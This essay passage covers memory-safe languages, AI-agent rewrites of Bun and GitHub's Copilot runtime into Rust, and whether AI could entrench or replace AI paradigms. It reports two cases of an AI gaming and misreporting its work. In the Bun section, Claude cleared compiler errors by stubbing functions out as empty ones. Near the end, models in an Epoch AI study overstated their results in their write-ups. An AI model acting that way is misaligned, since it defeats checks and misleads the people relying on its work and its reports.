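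The main objection is that the world is much harder to model than a train. Andrew Dickson argues in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, and that nobody has the detailed models or measurements needed to prove, for example, that an AI system's actions won't harm people's health. Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, as the brake's minimum of 0.8 was. This approach works where engineers know the worst case.

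The alignment tax therefore depends more on the job than on computing power. For a train or a power grid, the tax is mostly the work of writing the model and the specification, which safety engineers often do anyway. For a general assistant, nobody knows how to write a specification that covers everything it might do, so insisting on proof today would mean doing without the assistant.

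## Moving software to safer languages, and what AI does to the cost of switching

Most operating systems and web browsers still depend on the programming language C, which dates from the early 1970s, and its extension C++, which dates from the 1980s. Programmers have long known that both are unsafe because they let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. A practical alternative now exists, and its safety benefit is fairly easy to measure. AI has also begun to make switching much less work, which could matter for lock-in in AI development itself.

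### What a memory error is

Suppose a C program sets aside space for a name of eight letters and somebody enters 20. C doesn't check the length automatically, so the extra 12 letters can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If the overwritten memory includes the address of the instruction the program will run next, an attacker can pick letters that send the program somewhere else. In another common error, called "use after free", a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps its address. Once another part of the program reuses that memory, the old address leads to the wrong data.

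Memory errors cause so many security flaws because almost any line that handles memory can contain one, and the program may work normally until an attacker finds the error. In 2019 Microsoft attributed about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year to memory errors.

Languages such as Java prevent most of these errors, but they usually rely on a background process that cleans up unused memory. That process takes time and memory that the core of an operating system can't always spare. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, requires every piece of memory to have one owner. It frees the memory when the owner is finished and rejects code that could use it afterwards. Programmers can relax some of these rules only in sections they mark "unsafe".

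So C was a reasonable choice for this kind of work for about forty years. After 2015, it stayed in place mainly because of the code that already existed. Rust makes up 0.39 percent of the Linux kernel's 31 million lines, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Old code also contains years of fixes and special cases that nobody recorded elsewhere, which is why Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls it the most faithful specification of a product. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, and many engineers treated his warning as a rule.

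### Android changed only its new code

Google moved new Android development towards Rust and other memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Google (2022) reported that about 21 percent of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code.

| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number |
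|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | under 50 |
| 2025 | under 20% | not given |

The 2025 figure comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory flaws fell along with their share, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

This worked quickly even though millions of lines of C and C++ remain in use. Google's explanation is that code gets safer with age, because people keep finding and fixing its flaws. In 2024 it reported that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

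Suppose a company adds the same amount of C every year, and each year's code produces 100 memory flaws in its first year, then 30 percent fewer each year than the year before. The total across all its code levels off at about 333 flaws a year. If the company then writes all its new code in a safe language, the total falls to 233 after one year and 56 after five, without anyone rewriting old code. Android's actual decline was of a similar size, although Google was still adding some C and C++, so other security work probably helped. Petrol cars don't improve with age in this way, and they keep burning petrol until their owners replace them.

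Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, but the difference is clearly huge. Google also had to undo Rust changes only a quarter as often, and they spent 25 percent less time in review (The Hacker News, 2025). Once Google's programmers had learned Rust, the extra safety seems to have had no lasting downside.

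Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced its basic commands with Rust versions, and an audit of the new code found 113 problems. None were memory errors, but one let a mistyped command stop every process the user had permission to stop. According to Botmonster Tech, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks Rust would have prevented about 80 percent of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says Rust fixes only "a few easy bugs".

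Google could move from C++ to Rust gradually because the two languages can work together in one program, and each new Rust component is safer even if the rest stays in C++. A neural network is harder to change gradually. Its parts are trained together, so making one layer readable leaves the rest as opaque as before.

### Two rewrites by AI agents

Some programs have parts that are too closely connected to replace gradually, or flaws in old code that need fixing sooner than a gradual change would allow. AI has lowered the cost of completely rewriting these programs.

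Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. JavaScript is the main language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner lists many crashes and leaks that his team had fixed one at a time. He had ruled out a rewrite because it would have taken three engineers about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. In May 2026 he tried one with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

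Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes, not its reasoning. When the files were ready, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. Claude got rid of some of these by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

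Bun's team had written its tests in another language, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. The tests make more than a million checks. After 11 days, the new code passed all of them on every type of computer that Bun supports, and he merged it.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot programming agent from TypeScript to Rust. This case is less relevant to safety, because TypeScript was already memory-safe. GitHub wanted better performance and a version that other programs could include directly. The engineer who led the work says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents.

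| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staff | One engineer | One engineer for about three weeks in total, with a team behind him |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |

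The figures for staff and cost come from the engineers themselves. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives GitHub's. Three engineers work about 750 days in a year, compared with Sumner's 11 days, which suggests that human labour fell by a factor of nearly 70. This estimate excludes the later repairs and 11 rounds of security review.

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime to Rust piece by piece and released 135 versions along the way. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that GitHub used automated tests and human review, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

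Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But Anthropic does ship the new version inside its own programming tool, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy. The new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. It also introduced 19 known bugs, since fixed, mostly where code looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a Zig check always carries out the instruction inside it, while the Rust compiler leaves the similar Rust check, including the instruction inside it, out of the finished program. About 4 percent of the new code is still in "unsafe" sections, partly because Bun relies on libraries in C and C++.

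Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision for a project like Bun". If such rewrites become routine, one of the best examples of lock-in in computing will be much weaker. However, these rewrites were of well-tested programs whose owners understood them. Microsoft has advertised a plan to replace a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, aiming for a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner has roughly matched that pace once, but many old systems have far fewer checks than the million he had. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a huge system in months.

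### Why an AI paradigm is harder to replace

In both rewrites, the old program showed what the new one had to do. Engineer's Codex argues that this is why AI agents are so good at rewrites, and that entirely new designs are harder because nobody can fully check the result.

Part of the work of changing an AI paradigm resembles a software rewrite. MiniMax gave immature software as one reason for going back to full attention. An AI agent can write a fast program for a new kind of layer and check its output against a slow, simple version. By writing the missing tools, AI could give a new technology some of the advantage that the established one has gained from earlier adopters. Researchers who converted trained transformers to other architectures also had originals to copy.

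But a copy can inherit the original's faults. Bun's new Rust code kept a mistake from the Zig version, which could try to use a position just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program when this happened, whereas the Zig version could have overwritten other data. A neural network that imitates a deceptive one may learn to deceive too, and no equivalent of Rust's checks would stop it.

A completely new paradigm has no original to copy, so somebody has to invent the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether AI models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Sumner used an earlier version of Fable 5 to rewrite Bun. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.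 Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of that method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, and the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are not much evidence, and models are improving quickly. Still, both studies suggest that AI has so far reduced the work of carrying out an idea much more than the work of finding a good one.

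Searches for new architectures have been more successful. In 2021 Google researchers used an automated search to improve the transformer. In some of their tests, the result, Primer, reached the same quality with about a quarter to a third of the computing power. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Yixiu Liu and colleagues had language models propose new forms of linear attention, write the code, train small networks and learn from the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU hours, the researchers reported 106 designs that beat their human-made starting point.

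These searches had a quick, easy measure of success and started from designs that already worked. They show that AI can find useful variations, which could help a recurrent or hybrid design catch up with the transformer. But developers already switch between such designs fairly easily. The searches provide little evidence about whether AI could find a paradigm as different from today's as neural networks were from hand-written rules. If AI makes small changes easier while large ones stay hard, it could even strengthen the current paradigm.

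### Would AI favour the methods it learned from?

AI systems learn most about the methods that people have written most about. In *LLMs Love Python* (2025), Lukas Twist and colleagues found that language models used Python, a very popular language, for 90 to 97 percent of problems that could be solved in any language. When asked to start projects for which Python was unsuitable, they chose it 58 percent of the time. Similarly, the best designs in Liu and colleagues' search relied heavily on components that human researchers already used.

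AI assistants create a new way for abundant data to cause lock-in. When more people use a method, they publish more code and papers about it, so AI assistants get better at it and the next person can adopt it more easily. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects AI-based software production to create new path dependencies of a different kind, in which control over the means of producing software becomes more important.

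The bias is probably weaker when people give clear instructions. Claude wrote hundreds of thousands of lines of good Rust because Sumner asked for Rust and gave it a detailed guide. A laboratory that wanted to explore an unpopular AI method could do the same, and could have agents write the textbooks, examples and software that the method lacks. Trials would cost less, so more designs could be tried again after disappointing early results. Even with better programming tools, somebody would still have to choose the method and pay for the large training runs.

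Safety is harder to check than performance. Sumner's tests showed that Bun still worked, and Rust's compiler enforced the memory rules outside code marked unsafe. Neither check depended on Claude's opinion of its own code. A developer who asked AI agents to build a more controllable kind of AI could test its abilities in the usual ways, but would have no tool like the compiler to reject a system that people can't control.
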